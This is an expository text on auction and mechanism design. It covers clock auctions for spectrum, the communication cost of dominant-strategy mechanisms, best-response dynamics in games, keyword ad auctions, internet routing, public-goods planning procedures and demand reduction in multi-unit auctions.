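The auctioneer is therefore free to choose almost any rule for moving prices. The agency needed this freedom because it had to find channels for every station that stayed on the air while satisfying more than a million interference constraints. It lowered a station's offer only when software could find room for it alongside the stations already staying on the air. This took about 75,000 checks, and if the software ran out of time on one, the agency assumed there was no room.

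VCG payments would have required much more accurate computation. Each payment is the difference between two very large totals. With 2,000 stations, a 1 per cent error in one total is 20 times the value of an average station. Errors of that size would have given stations a reason to misreport.

This simplicity sacrifices some efficiency, because a clock auction never goes back to an offer it has rejected, even if later departures make that offer look attractive. In simulations of a smaller version of the problem, the value lost by stations leaving the air was on average 5 per cent above the minimum. But the buyer paid 24 per cent less than it would have under VCG. Computing a VCG outcome took more than 90 days of processor time on average, while simulating the clock auction took less than an hour and a half.

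### Why bundles are different

A bidder who wants several items may drop one and still win another. Rivals can react to the drop by making that other item cheaper or more expensive, so the outcome of dropping an item is no longer certain.

Suppose two identical licences are for sale, and everyone knows the following except for the two uncertain numbers:

| | Value of a first licence | Added value of a second |
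|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 or 9 | 1 |
| Bob | 10 | 2 or 6 |

In every case, the efficient allocation gives Alice and Bob one licence each. Alice's VCG payment is the value Bob loses by not getting her licence, which is 2 or 6, and Bob's payment is 1. Suppose the auctioneer asks Alice what a first licence is worth to her, and then asks Bob, who has heard her answer, what a second would add for him. Honest answers form an ex post equilibrium.

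But Bob could plan to answer 6 if Alice says 10, and 2 if she says 9. If her value is 10, honesty leaves her with 10 − 6 = 4, and claiming 9 leaves her with 10 − 2 = 8. The plan costs Bob nothing, since his own payment is 1 either way. The auctioneer can't detect it, because both of Bob's answers would be honest for some valuation. (With only two licences the auctioneer could skip the question to Alice, but in a larger auction it would need such answers to decide who gets how many.)

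The general argument has four steps:

1. Alice moves first, and two of her possible valuations call for different messages, X and Y.
2. Bob sees her message. If two of his own valuations start with the same message and differ only later, he can act on one of them after X and on the other after Y.
3. If his later behaviour matters to Alice, he can use this freedom to punish one message and reward the other. For one of her valuations, the honest message is then no longer the best choice.
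4. To keep honesty dominant, the mechanism must either guarantee Alice a good outcome whatever Bob does later, or make Bob commit himself before he sees her message.

Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022) state the restriction precisely in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*. If Alice could end up with the same bundle after two different messages in a given round, with the other bidders' messages in that round held fixed, she must pay the same price for it in every outcome that can still follow. In the example, Alice gets one licence after either answer, so her price can't depend on anything Bob says later, and he must state the value of his second licence at the same time as she answers.

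This leaves little to decide in later rounds. Dobzinski and colleagues show that, roughly speaking, a dominant-strategy mechanism for general valuations must settle a bidder's bundle and payment right after the bidder's first message, unless the bidder sends a special message that postpones the decision. An ascending auction for a fixed bundle has this form, with "I'm still in" as the postponing message.

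Truthfulness can remain dominant with some communication in later rounds if each message concerns only the bidder sending it. In one example, Alice and Bob can each win items only from their own half of the goods. In the first round, each sends a number that determines which pair of items the other can choose from. In the second, each takes the item they prefer from their pair. Neither can influence which pair they are offered, so honesty is dominant, and the two rounds need only about log m bits for m items. A single round would need about m log m bits, because each bidder would have to rank their items without knowing which pair will matter.

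### The cost of exact efficiency

Researchers measure communication as the number of bits the participants send in the worst case. They usually assume that everyone sees every message.

Rubinstein and colleagues were the first to show a large gap between the two standards, using two constructed problems with two participants each. In the first, the participants can compute the outcome with c bits if they cooperate, but any mechanism that makes honesty an ex post equilibrium needs a number of bits exponential in c. In the second, an ex post equilibrium needs C bits, and dominant strategies need a number exponential in C. If C is 100 and the larger number is 2¹⁰⁰, dominance raises the communication required from 100 bits to about 10³⁰. Both problems were artificial, so it remained unclear whether ordinary auctions have such a gap.

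Dobzinski and colleagues found that they do, even in two markets that computer scientists had considered easy. In the first, two bidders, Alice and Bob, compete for m identical units, and each further unit adds no more value than the one before. To find the efficient split, the auctioneer can start from an even split and ask whether Alice's next unit is worth more to her than Bob's last unit is to him. Each answer rules out half of the remaining splits, so about a million units take 20 steps, or very roughly 1,000 bits. With VCG payments, answering truthfully is an ex post equilibrium.

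If honesty is to be dominant, the bidders must send at least on the order of m log m bits, or about 20 million for a million units. The proof applies the argument about commitment to every possible split. Suppose Alice should get s units and Bob the rest. Bob's VCG payment is what Alice would gain from having all m units instead of s. If Bob would send different first messages under two valuations that lead to this split, Alice could make him pay more after one message than after the other, unless her own first message has already fixed her value for s units. Dobzinski and colleagues construct a set of valuations for which this happens at almost every split, so Alice's first message must reveal nearly her whole valuation.

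The second market has m different items and bidders whose valuations satisfy gross substitutes. Full efficiency can be achieved in an ex post equilibrium by communicating a number of bits polynomial in m. Achieving it in dominant strategies takes exponentially many bits, even with two bidders, because the first message must again describe values for a vast number of bundles. An auction of 100 items has about 10³⁰ bundles. If the communication needed for the ex post equilibrium grew as m³, it would be a million bits for the same auction.

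Dobzinski had earlier shown that for two bidders and sufficiently broad classes of valuations, any ex post mechanism has a dominant-strategy counterpart that needs only polynomially more communication. One such class includes all XOS valuations, in which a bidder has several lists of item values and a bundle is worth its highest total on any list. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that this equivalence fails for three bidders with general valuations.

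### Settling for less than full efficiency

An auctioneer might accept a slightly inefficient allocation to keep truthfulness dominant. For identical units with falling marginal values, Dobzinski and colleagues give a dominant-strategy mechanism that guarantees any chosen share of the maximum total value below 100 per cent, such as 99 per cent, with a modest number of questions.

For general valuations over m items, a deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism with polynomial communication can't guarantee more than 1/m^(1−ε) of the maximum total value, for any fixed ε above zero. With ε = 0.1 and 10,000 items, that is about 1/4,000. If bidders were honest without incentives, polynomial communication would be enough to guarantee about 1/√m, or 1 per cent of the maximum for 10,000 items. The dominant-strategy limit is not much better than the result of selling all the items as one lot in a second-price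 auction. That guarantees at least 1/m of the maximum, because at most m bidders can win anything in any allocation and none of them values its share more than the lot's winner values the whole lot.

This left open whether a good approximation is possible under gross substitutes. Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, proves that it is not, at least for deterministic mechanisms in very large auctions. Qiu gives the bidders 2^γ bits and asks what share of the maximum total value a mechanism can guarantee. The mechanism must not charge an honest bidder more than its bundle is worth to it, and it must not pay bidders. The table leaves out constant factors, and its example has a million items and 2⁴⁰ bits, or about a trillion:

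| Valuations | Limit on the guaranteed share | Example | Growth in items that halves the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | (γ/m)^(1/7) | about 1/4 | 128-fold |
| XOS | (γ/m)^(1/5) | about 1/8 | 32-fold |
| General | γ/m | 1/25,000 | 2-fold |

A known dominant-strategy mechanism achieves the limit for general valuations, up to a constant factor. For gross substitutes, the best achievable guarantee could be much worse than the table suggests. The best one Dobzinski and colleagues report is about 1/√m for m items, or one thousandth for a million items.

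However, the constants are large. For gross substitutes, the limit Qiu proves is 800 times weaker than the one in the table, so it rules out nothing until m/γ exceeds about 2 × 10²⁰. The theorem shows that the guaranteed share shrinks towards zero as auctions grow without bound, but it sets no limit for auctions of realistic size.

The proof shows that a good dominant-strategy mechanism would yield a good algorithm in which every bidder sends one message. Qiu starts from the first round in which some bidder, say Alice, would send different messages for two of her valuations. Every other bidder must reveal something in that round about how much it values a particular prize. Otherwise, it could punish one of Alice's messages and reward the other, and truthfulness would not be dominant for her. But once the other bidders' first messages also carry information, those messages can be punished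 or rewarded in the same way. A bidder that stands to do well must therefore have a strategy that guarantees it a good outcome whatever the others do later. The one-message algorithm can work out these guarantees from the first messages alone and allocate the items accordingly.

Qiu then describes auctions in which one message isn't enough. The bidders form groups, and each bidder has an exponentially long list of bundles it might value highly. In each group, only one of these bundles matters much for the total value, and only one bidder values it highly, but the bidders don't know which bundle it is. A short message can't cover the whole list. With a second round, the auctioneer could name the bundle and ask who wants it.

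### Two bidders

These auctions need many bidders, so Qiu treats the two-bidder case separately. Selling everything as one lot guarantees half of the maximum there, but how much better a mechanism can do is an open question.

Qiu proves that no dominant-strategy mechanism can guarantee 99.99 per cent without exponential communication, even for a narrow class of gross-substitutes valuations. The number of bits required grows roughly as 2^(m/1600), where m is the number of items, and passes a trillion at about 64,000 items. Unlike the results for many bidders, this also covers mechanisms that choose at random among deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms. It doesn't rule out a guarantee of 99 per cent.

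The positive result is a random mechanism that guarantees about 61.8 per cent with polynomial communication. It works for two bidders with submodular valuations, meaning that an item adds less value the more a bidder already has. This class includes gross substitutes. The mechanism combines two methods:

- It gives some of the items away at random. Random allocation alone guarantees half of the maximum.
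- For each of the rest, both bidders report a value. The higher bidder gets the right to buy the item at the lower bidder's figure, and each then buys its favourite bundle among the items it has a right to.

The second method works well when a bundle is worth about as much as the sum of its parts. When items overlap a lot in value, prices based on the reported values are too high and many items go unsold, but random allocation then does better than half. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy because the reports fix each bidder's prices before anyone buys, and neither bidder's purchases affect what the other can buy.

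### Where the bounds stop

All of these lower bounds describe the worst case, so they don't establish how much communication a typical spectrum auction would need to make truthful bidding a dominant strategy. Qiu's construction for many bidders is especially remote from practice because it also allows an enormous range of values, with the largest possible value exceeding 10¹⁵⁰ for only ten items.

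Random mechanisms can also do much better when there are many bidders. For general valuations, Dobzinski and colleagues cite one that guarantees a share of about 1/√m with polynomial communication and keeps honesty dominant whatever the random draw. This is the best guarantee possible even when incentives are ignored. For XOS valuations, and therefore for gross substitutes, Qiu cites one that guarantees about 1/(log log m)², which falls far more slowly as m grows than the limits for deterministic mechanisms.

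The bounds also depend on everyone seeing every message. If bidders could send the auctioneer private messages, Bob might not know which message Alice had sent. Dobzinski and colleagues point out that bidders would then have to trust the auctioneer not to leak anything. They know of only one case in which private messages help, an auction with several copies of each item.

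## When repeated best response is in a player's own interest

Because dominant strategies can be so hard to achieve when bidders want bundles, designers often settle for an ex post equilibrium. In 2011, Nisan, Schapira and colleagues asked a similar question about many kinds of games in which players move in some order and everyone sees the current moves. If all the players but one keep switching to whichever move is best against the others' current moves, when should the remaining player do the same?

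Repeated best response is easy to follow because a player has to know only its own payoffs and the others' current moves. It doesn't have to know the others' payoffs or forecast anything. Nisan, Schapira and colleagues assume that each player's payoff depends only on the final state. That assumption suits an ascending auction, where nobody pays or receives anything until the bidding stops.

### A game that rewards holding out

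Repeated best response can be a mistake even in a game with two players and two moves each. In the game below, the row player chooses T or B and the column player chooses L or R. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the game is played only once, the row player should choose T, which gives them 1 more than B whatever the column player does. Under repeated best response, the row player moves to T, the column player responds with L, and play ends there, with the row player getting 2.

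Now suppose the row player stays at B. The column player's best response is R, so play ends at B and R, and the row player gets 3. The row player has to turn down a gain every time it moves, since switching to T would immediately raise its payoff from 3 to 4. But the column player would then switch to L, leaving the row player with 2. A move that is dominant when the game is played once can therefore be a poor choice against an opponent who reacts to it.

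### Games with a clear outcome

Nisan, Schapira and colleagues identified a class of games in which holding out never pays. Ferraioli and Penna (2012), in *Imperfect best-response mechanisms*, restate the definitions. A move sᵢ is a never-best-response for player i if, for every combination s₋ᵢ of the others' moves, player i has some other move sᵢ′ with

uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Which move is better may depend on what the other players do. Suppose move a yields 3 against L and 0 against R, move b yields 0 against L and 3 against R, and move c yields 1 against either. Neither a nor b is always better than c, but c is never a best response.

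Deleting moves that are never best responses gives a smaller game, in which more moves may never be best responses. If repeated deletion can reduce the game to a single combination of moves, the game is solvable by eliminating never-best-responses. The remaining combination is the game's only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination from which no player gains by changing only its own move.

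The opening game can be solved this way. The row player deletes B. The column player then deletes R, which is never a best response once only T is left. That leaves T and L.

A solvable game has a clear outcome if, for each player i, there is an order of deletions such that, just before i first deletes a move, no remaining combination of moves gives i a higher payoff than the final equilibrium does. The order may differ between players.

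The column player meets this condition in the opening game. By the time it deletes R, the row player has only T left, and L gives the column player 1 while R gives it 0. The row player does not meet the condition. It has to delete first, because the column player cannot delete a move while both T and B remain. At that point the row player's best combination is T and R, which gives it 4, while the equilibrium gives it 2. If T and L gave the row player 5, the outcome would be clear, and the row player could not gain by staying at B.

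### The theorem and its proof

Nisan, Schapira and colleagues prove two results:

1. In every solvable game, repeated best response converges to the equilibrium from any starting point, whatever the order of moves, even if several players move at once.
2. If the game also has a clear outcome, no player can gain by departing from repeated best response while the others follow it.

The number of rounds needed is at most the number of available moves, summed over the players, minus the number of players. A round here is any stretch of play in which every player moves at least once. The opening game has four moves and two players, so it takes at most two rounds.

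Convergence follows from the order of deletions. The player whose moves are deleted first never has a reason to use them, so it stops using them from its first turn onward. Play then stays within the smaller game, where the player whose moves are deleted next stops using them from its next turn onward. This continues until only the equilibrium remains.

To prove the second result, let player i follow any plan while the others keep best-responding. Take i's own order of deletions, and stop just before i would delete a move. Every move deleted so far belongs to another player and is a bad response to everything i might do, so the other players abandon these moves whatever i does. In the remaining game, the equilibrium is i's favourite outcome. Player i therefore can't do better than the equilibrium, which it can reach by best-responding.

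This argument also covers a player who keeps the game from settling. That player's payoff is then defined as the highest one it keeps returning to, which also can't exceed its equilibrium payoff. In the opening game, the row player's deletion comes first, so the row player is free to steer the column player.

If the game has a clear outcome for all the payoffs the players might have, repeated best response is an ex post equilibrium. It isn't necessarily a dominant strategy, because a rival could plan to punish a best response, as the bidder in the visible-bid auction does.

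The theorem covers a narrow class of games, but some of that narrowness is unavoidable. In *Best-Response Dynamics Out of Sync*, Engelberg, Fabrikant and colleagues allow news of each move to arrive after an arbitrary delay, so players may respond to outdated information. If every best response is unique and there are either only two players or only two moves per player, play is certain to converge exactly when repeatedly deleting dominated moves leaves a single combination of moves. For larger games, they prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether play must converge, even with only eleven players.

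### Breaking ties

The definition of a never-best-response requires another move to be strictly better, so a tie can block a deletion. In this game from Ferraioli and Penna, with the moves relabelled, the row player is indifferent when the column player chooses L:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

D and L form the only equilibrium. If the row player chooses at random when indifferent, it will eventually switch to U. The column player then moves to R, the row player returns to D, the column player returns to L, and the cycle can start again. If the row player instead keeps its current strategy when indifferent, play stays at the equilibrium once it gets there.

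Nisan, Schapira and colleagues break ties by giving each player a fixed ranking of its own moves. This ranking may depend only on the player's own private information. When several moves are equally good, the player chooses the highest-ranked one. If the row player ranks D above U, it can delete U, because D is better against R and ranks higher when the two tie against L. The column player can then delete R, so the game becomes solvable.

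Under a fixed ranking, a bidder also cannot vary its choice among equally good bids to reward or punish someone. The freedom to do so caused trouble in the visible-bid auction.

### Keyword auctions

Ties of this kind matter a great deal in the auctions that search engines use to sell advertising positions. When someone searches for a word such as "Hawaii", the auction determines which advertisements appear and in what order. Advertisers can change their bids at any time, often with software, so they can easily respond to each other. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) reports that such auctions brought in over 98 per cent of Google's $6.14 billion revenue in 2005.

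One example has two ad positions and three advertisers. The top position gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100. A click is worth $10 to advertiser 1, $4 to advertiser 2 and $2 to advertiser 3.

In the auction design that the company Overture introduced in 1997, each advertiser paid its own bid for every click. If advertiser 2 bids $2.01 to guarantee a position, advertiser 1 needs to bid only $2.02 to get the top one. Advertiser 2 then bids $2.03, advertiser 1 bids $2.04, and so on. Once the top position costs more than about $3, advertiser 2 does better by returning to $2.01, and the bids start rising again. Repeated best response never settles, because the game has no pure equilibrium.

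Google changed the payment rule in 2002 by introducing the generalized second-price auction. The highest bidder gets the top position, the next bidder gets the second, and each pays the next-highest bid for every click. An advertiser's own bid no longer sets its price, but truthful bidding still isn't a dominant strategy. Suppose the top position gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 199, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. If everyone bids truthfully, advertiser 1 takes the top position and earns 200 × (10 − 4) = 1,200 dollars an hour. If it bids $3 instead, it takes the second position and earns 199 × (10 − 2) = 1,592 dollars an hour.

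Under the new rule, each advertiser has a range of best responses. In the original example, when advertiser 1 bids 10, advertiser 2 does best to take the second position at a price of 2, which it can do with any bid between 2 and 10. But the bid it chooses determines what advertiser 1 pays, and so how advertiser 1 will respond.

Cary, Das and colleagues (2007), in *Greedy Bidding Strategies for Keyword Auctions*, examine a rule for choosing within the range, called balanced bidding. Let θₛ be the number of clicks in position s, pₛ its price per click and v the advertiser's value for a click. The advertiser first finds the position s that would give it the largest surplus at current bids. It then chooses the bid b that satisfies

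θₛ(v − pₛ) = θₛ₋₁(v − b).

At this bid, the advertiser is indifferent between its chosen position at the current price and the next position up at a price of b. For advertiser 2, 100 × (4 − 2) = 200 × (4 − b), so b = 3.

*On Best-Response Bidding in GSP Auctions* (Cary, Das and colleagues, 2007) explains why advertiser 2 might choose to bid 3. If it bid 3.90, advertiser 1 could retaliate by bidding 3.89. Advertiser 2 would then get the top position at a price of 3.89, and its surplus would fall from 200 dollars an hour to 22. If advertiser 2 bid 3, being undercut in the same way would not reduce its surplus. A much lower bid would make it easier for the advertiser below to push advertiser 2 down.

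In the example, balanced bidding settles quickly from truthful bids of 10, 4 and 2. Advertiser 3 can't profitably win a position, so it keeps bidding its value of 2. Advertiser 2 lowers its bid to 3. Advertiser 1 keeps the top position and, since there is no position above it, bids 6.50, halfway between its value of 10 and its price of 3. No advertiser then wants to change its bid. Advertiser 1 pays 3 dollars a click and advertiser 2 pays 2.

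These are the VCG payments. Without advertiser 1, the others would get a value of 200 × 4 + 100 × 2 = 1,000 dollars an hour. With advertiser 1, they get 400, so it should pay the difference of 600, or 3 dollars for each of its 200 clicks. Without advertiser 2, advertiser 3 would get 100 clicks worth 2 dollars each, so advertiser 2 should pay 200, or 2 dollars a click.

Advertiser 2 can't do better by holding out at some other bid while its rivals keep using balanced bidding:

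| Advertiser 2's fixed bid | Result | Its surplus per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | No position, because advertiser 3 outbids it | 0 |
| Between 2 and 6 | Second position at 2 dollars a click | 200 |
| Above 6 | Top position at 6 dollars a click | −400 |

In the last row, advertiser 1 prefers to give up the top position for the second at 2 dollars a click. Its balanced bid is then 6, which is more than a click is worth to advertiser 2. Advertiser 1 also can't do better than best response. It earns 1,400 dollars an hour at the top, where advertiser 2 always bids 3 against it, and would earn only 800 in the second position.

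Nisan and colleagues prove in their paper on auctions that repeated best response is incentive compatible and leads to the VCG outcome, both in the generalized second-price auction and in auctions where each bidder wants only one item.

### When bids don't settle

Cary and colleagues show that whether bids settle depends on which best response advertisers choose and on the order in which they update. Bids almost never settle if each advertiser always chooses the highest bid in its range, to push up the price for its competitor, or if each always chooses the lowest. Balanced bidding always settles when there are two positions, but it can cycle when there are three or more.

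One of their examples has positions with click rates of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and four advertisers who value a click at 161, 160, 159 and 100. The bids start at 130.50, 130, 129.50 and 100, and everyone updates at the same time. The top position looks cheap to each of the first three advertisers, so they all aim for it and raise their bids to 145.50, 145.25 and 144.75. The top position then looks expensive compared with the lowest one, which still costs 100 per click. All three aim for the lowest position, and their bids return to their starting values.

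Cary and colleagues also find that bids can cycle when advertisers update one at a time in a fixed order. But if a randomly chosen advertiser updates each time, balanced bidding converges with probability 1. From any set of bids, some order of updates leads to the equilibrium, and random selection eventually produces such an order. Balanced bidding also converges when everyone updates at once, provided advertisers may aim only for their current position or a lower one.

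The clear-outcome theorem can't cover balanced bidding with three positions, because it would guarantee convergence under every order of moves, and balanced bidding fails to converge under at least one. One difference is that the theorem assumes players break ties using a fixed ranking of moves, whereas an advertiser's balanced bid depends on current prices.

The assumption that payoffs depend only on the final state also fits keyword auctions poorly, because advertisers pay for clicks throughout the auction. An advertiser might accept worse results today to influence its rivals tomorrow, and Edelman and colleagues note that the repeated game has an extremely large set of equilibria. The early evidence they cite is mixed. Studies of several auctions found that bids and rankings fluctuated, which might reflect strategies that depend on past bids. But the economist Hal Varian found that prices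 in Google's auction were reasonably close to those predicted by a family of equilibria that includes the one with VCG payments.

### Matching, congestion and routing

Other applications fit the theorem more directly. Arnosti, in *Resumo do artigo*, a summary of the 2011 paper, outlines how the deletions work in three of them. (A fourth concerns sharing the cost of a service.)

In the first, medical interns and hospitals look for partners, and every hospital ranks the interns in the same order. The top-ranked intern and that intern's favourite hospital are each other's first choice, so both can delete every other proposal. The same then holds for another pair among those who remain, and so on. Each participant ends up with the best partner still available when it makes its deletions, so the outcome is clear. The argument requires the shared ranking, or another condition that rules out longer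 cycles in which each participant prefers the next to the one before.

The second application concerns data traffic. Each sender chooses a transmission rate, and each link divides its capacity equally among the senders that use it. Suppose the most crowded link has a capacity of 12 and three senders, so each can get 4. No other link offers them less than 4, so all three senders can delete any lower rate. To show that a particular sender has no reason to deviate, the proof deletes that sender's low rates last. By then the equilibrium is the best outcome that sender can still get, which is why the definition of a clear outcome allows a different order of deletion for each player.

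The third is internet routing. The internet consists of networks owned by different companies, which find routes using the Border Gateway Protocol. Each company repeatedly learns its neighbours' routes to a destination, sends its traffic through the neighbour whose route it likes best, and announces its new route. Levin, Schapira and Zohar (2008), in *Interdomain Routing and Games*, model this as repeated best response. It converges if the companies' preferences contain no "dispute wheel", a circle in which each company would rather send its traffic through the next than use its own path to the destination. Without a dispute wheel, some company can always secure its favourite among the routes still possible and rule out its other routes.

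However, the theorem assumes that players see each other's actual moves, and a company could announce a route it doesn't have. Levin and colleagues give an example in which companies 1, 2 and M want to reach a destination D:

| Company | Favourite route | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2–D | 1–D |
| 2 | 2–M–D | 2–D |
| M | M–1–D | M–1–2–D |

M has no direct link to D, so company 2 can't get its favourite route. If everyone best-responds honestly, company 2 sends its traffic straight to D, company 1 goes through company 2, and M gets its second choice. But M can keep telling company 2 that it has a direct link. Company 2 then sends its traffic to M, so company 1 loses its favourite route and goes straight to D. M now gets its favourite route, M–1–D.

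Companies could profit by lying about their routes unless the protocol is changed to let them check, for example with cryptographic signatures, that an announced route is really available to the neighbour announcing it. Levin and colleagues prove that with this check and no dispute wheel, no company can gain by departing from best response, even without payments. Nor can a group of companies depart from it together and make one member better off without making another member worse off.

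### Occasional mistakes

The theorem also assumes that players never make mistakes. Ferraioli and Penna study players who fail to choose a best response with a small probability each time they move. They find that rare errors can keep a game from converging and can make it profitable for another player to deviate from best response deliberately.

Their example of failed convergence is a chain of n players who each choose 0 or 1. A player prefers 1 if everyone earlier in the chain is playing 1, and otherwise prefers 0. The game is easy to solve because player 1 always prefers 1, so player 2 should also choose 1, and so on down the chain.

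With some orders of moves, however, one mistake can reach the end of the chain even though the player who made it soon corrects it. For four players, one such order is 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, repeated. Suppose player 1 chooses 0 by mistake on its first turn. Player 2 responds with 0. Player 1 corrects itself, but player 3 moves before player 2 moves again, so player 3 also chooses 0. Player 2 then corrects itself, but player 4 moves before player 3 can do the same, so player 4 also chooses 0. Player 4 can't correct this until the end of the next cycle.

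For n players, a cycle of this kind takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ moves, or about a million with 21 players, so even very rare mistakes are likely to occur before it ends. In the 21-player case, if the last player starts at 0, an error rate of about 9 in a million is enough to keep the probability of being at the equilibrium below roughly 10 per cent at any given time. Ferraioli and Penna adapt the example to internet routing, using preferences that fit a standard model of the commercial relations between networks.

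The order of moves therefore matters only when players make mistakes. Ferraioli and Penna also prove that play reaches the equilibrium with high probability if errors are rare enough relative to the time it takes for everyone to move and the number of deletions needed. If players take turns, the error rate has to fall only polynomially as the game grows, rather than exponentially.

Their second example shows how mistakes affect incentives:

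| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | L + 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, L |

Here L is a large number. The row player always prefers top, and the column player's best response to top is left, so the game has a clear outcome at top and left. Without mistakes, neither player can gain by deviating.

Now suppose players make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff, as in a common model called logit response. When the column player chooses left, a mistake would reduce the row player's payoff by L + 2, so the row player almost never makes one. When the column player chooses right, the same mistake reduces the row player's payoff by only 1 and happens more often. The column player may therefore do best to stay at right and wait for the row player's mistakes, since it gets L from each one.

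If L is 1,000 and the row player mistakenly responds to right with bottom 1 per cent of the time, the column player averages 10 by always choosing right, but less than 1.1 by following the same error-prone best-response rule as the row player. The same problem can arise at any error rate above zero if L is large enough.

Following the prescribed rule is again in a player's interest if mistakes are rare enough and the player's equilibrium payoff is sufficiently larger than the payoffs from its alternatives. A small advantage isn't enough when the player would gain a great deal from someone else's rare mistake.

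### Planning procedures for public goods

Economists had studied a related problem about 40 years earlier. A public good such as street lighting benefits everyone, so people may understate its value to reduce what they pay. Around 1970, Jacques Drèze and Dominique de la Vallée Poussin, and independently Edmond Malinvaud, proposed procedures in which a planner adjusts the quantity gradually. At each instant, people report how much they would pay for a little more of the good, and the planner uses the reports to change the quantity and transfer money between people.

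Laffont and Maskin (1983), in *A Characterization of Strongly Locally Incentive Compatible Planning Procedures with Public Goods*, give the formulas. Let θᵢ be the amount person i would really pay, minus that person's share of the cost, and let rᵢ be the corresponding report. The quantity changes at a rate Y equal to the sum of the reports. Each person pays rᵢY in addition to the cost share and receives a fraction δᵢ of Y², where the fractions add up to 1. Measured in money, person i's welfare rises at the rate

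(θᵢ − rᵢ)Y + δᵢY².

A person who reports honestly gains δᵢY², which can't be negative whatever the others report. A dishonest report could bring a loss, so honesty is the safest choice at each instant. Drèze and de la Vallée Poussin proved this and showed that honest reports form a Nash equilibrium at the point where the procedure stops.

But the safest report isn't always the most profitable. Suppose three people each receive a third of Y². Person 1 has a net value of 6, and the others' reports add up to 6. If person 1 honestly reports 6, Y is 12 and person 1 gains 144/3 = 48. If person 1 reports 3 instead, Y falls to 9 and person 1 gains 3 × 9 + 81/3 = 54.

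In 1979, John Roberts examined what happens if everyone misreports in this way. At each instant, people choose reports that form a Nash equilibrium for that instant's gains. Roberts proved that the procedure still reaches a Pareto optimum, an outcome in which no one can gain unless someone else loses, though more slowly. The formulas above imply that with three people, the quantity changes at half the rate it would if everyone reported honestly.

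Green and Laffont (1978), in *An Incentive Compatible Planning Procedure for Public Good Production*, changed the payments so that honesty is dominant at each instant, as long as people ignore their tiny effect on the money the planner hands back. The procedure applies the idea behind the VCG payment continuously. If someone's report changes whether the quantity rises or falls, that person pays for the net loss this causes the others.

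The result holds only for people who are myopic, meaning they care only about how fast their welfare is rising at that moment. A report also changes the quantity and the distribution of money from which the procedure continues, so someone who looks ahead might accept a smaller gain now to steer the process, much as the row player did by staying at B. Laffont and Maskin point out that no procedure can both give people dominant strategies over the whole path and always reach a Pareto optimum. They therefore assume myopia to keep the outcome efficient.

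Later work relaxed this assumption or built on it. Sato modelled people who look ahead, but not to the end of the procedure. Cabrales and Serrano (2011), in *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics*, assume myopic adjustment and study which outcomes a designer can bring about. They find that when people have private information, a designer can make play settle on the intended outcomes only if the rule that selects them is incentive compatible.

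## Why bidders gain by demanding less than they want

Like Green and Laffont's planning procedure, an ascending auction that counts on straightforward bidding relies on participants being short-sighted. The case for bidding this way has three premises:

1. The bid is the best one at current prices.
2. Current prices may be final, because bidders rarely know which round will be the last.
3. The bid doesn't move later prices.

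The first is true by definition. The second is a good reason for caution, since a bidder who asks for something it doesn't want may have to buy it. But the third is false, because prices in an ascending auction depend on what bidders ask for. *Bidding Strategies for Simultaneous Ascending Auctions* (2008) calls this the own price effect.

When only one item is for sale, a bidder can't gain by leaving early to keep the price down, because it loses the item. But a bidder that would win several units can ask for one fewer. The price may then stop rising sooner, and the bidder pays less for every unit it still wins. Economists call this demand reduction.

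### Three units at one price

Suppose three identical units are for sale at a single price, which rises from 0 until the bidders want no more than three units in total. The bidders value successive units as follows:

| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone bids straightforwardly, the bidders start by asking for six units in total. B gives up its second unit at 2 and A gives up its third at 3, which leaves four requests. The price then rises to 6, where C drops out. If A instead asks for one unit throughout, the bidders request only four units at the start, and the auction ends when B gives up its second unit at 2.

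| | Everyone straightforward | A asks for one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Final price | 6 | 2 |
| A's surplus | 18 − 12 = 6 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| B's surplus | 7 − 6 = 1 | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| C's surplus | 0 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Seller's revenue | 18 | 6 |
| Total value | 25 | 23 |

All three bidders gain at the seller's expense. The total value falls by 2 because a unit worth 8 to A goes to C, who values it at 6. (A's VCG payment for two units would be 8 rather than 12.)

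More generally, suppose a bidder would win k units at price p, and dropping the last one would lower the price to p′. The bidder loses a surplus of vₖ − p on the unit it drops, where vₖ is its value for that unit, and saves p − p′ on each of the others. Dropping the unit pays if

(k − 1)(p − p′) > vₖ − p.

For A, the saving is 1 × (6 − 2) = 4 and the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. A bidder who would win only one unit has no other unit to save on, so the left side is zero.

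A can do this without cooperation from B or C, but it has to judge how high C will go. A gains by reducing demand only if C's value is above 5. If C valued a unit at 4, straightforward bidding would end at a price of 4 and leave A with 18 − 8 = 10, so asking for only one unit would be a mistake.

A could wait to see how long C stays in before reducing its demand. Once B has given up its second unit, A can end the auction at any price p by cutting its demand to one unit, for a surplus of 10 − p. As the price rises with C still in, A learns more about C's value but gains less from cutting back. Once the price reaches 4, cutting back gives A no more than the surplus of 6 it would get from straightforward bidding.

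B can also demand less than it wants. If A and B both ask for one unit from the start, the three requests match the supply immediately and everyone gets a unit at a price of 0. None of them can gain by asking for more, since that would only raise the price. The seller's revenue falls from 18 to 0, although no bidder has broken a rule or communicated with another.

### How general the problem is

Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014), in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, study uniform-price auctions, in which every winner pays the same price per unit. In their model, bidders submit sealed bids for each quantity, and the highest rejected bid sets the price. They argue that most of their results also apply to ascending auctions in which identical items sell for about the same price.

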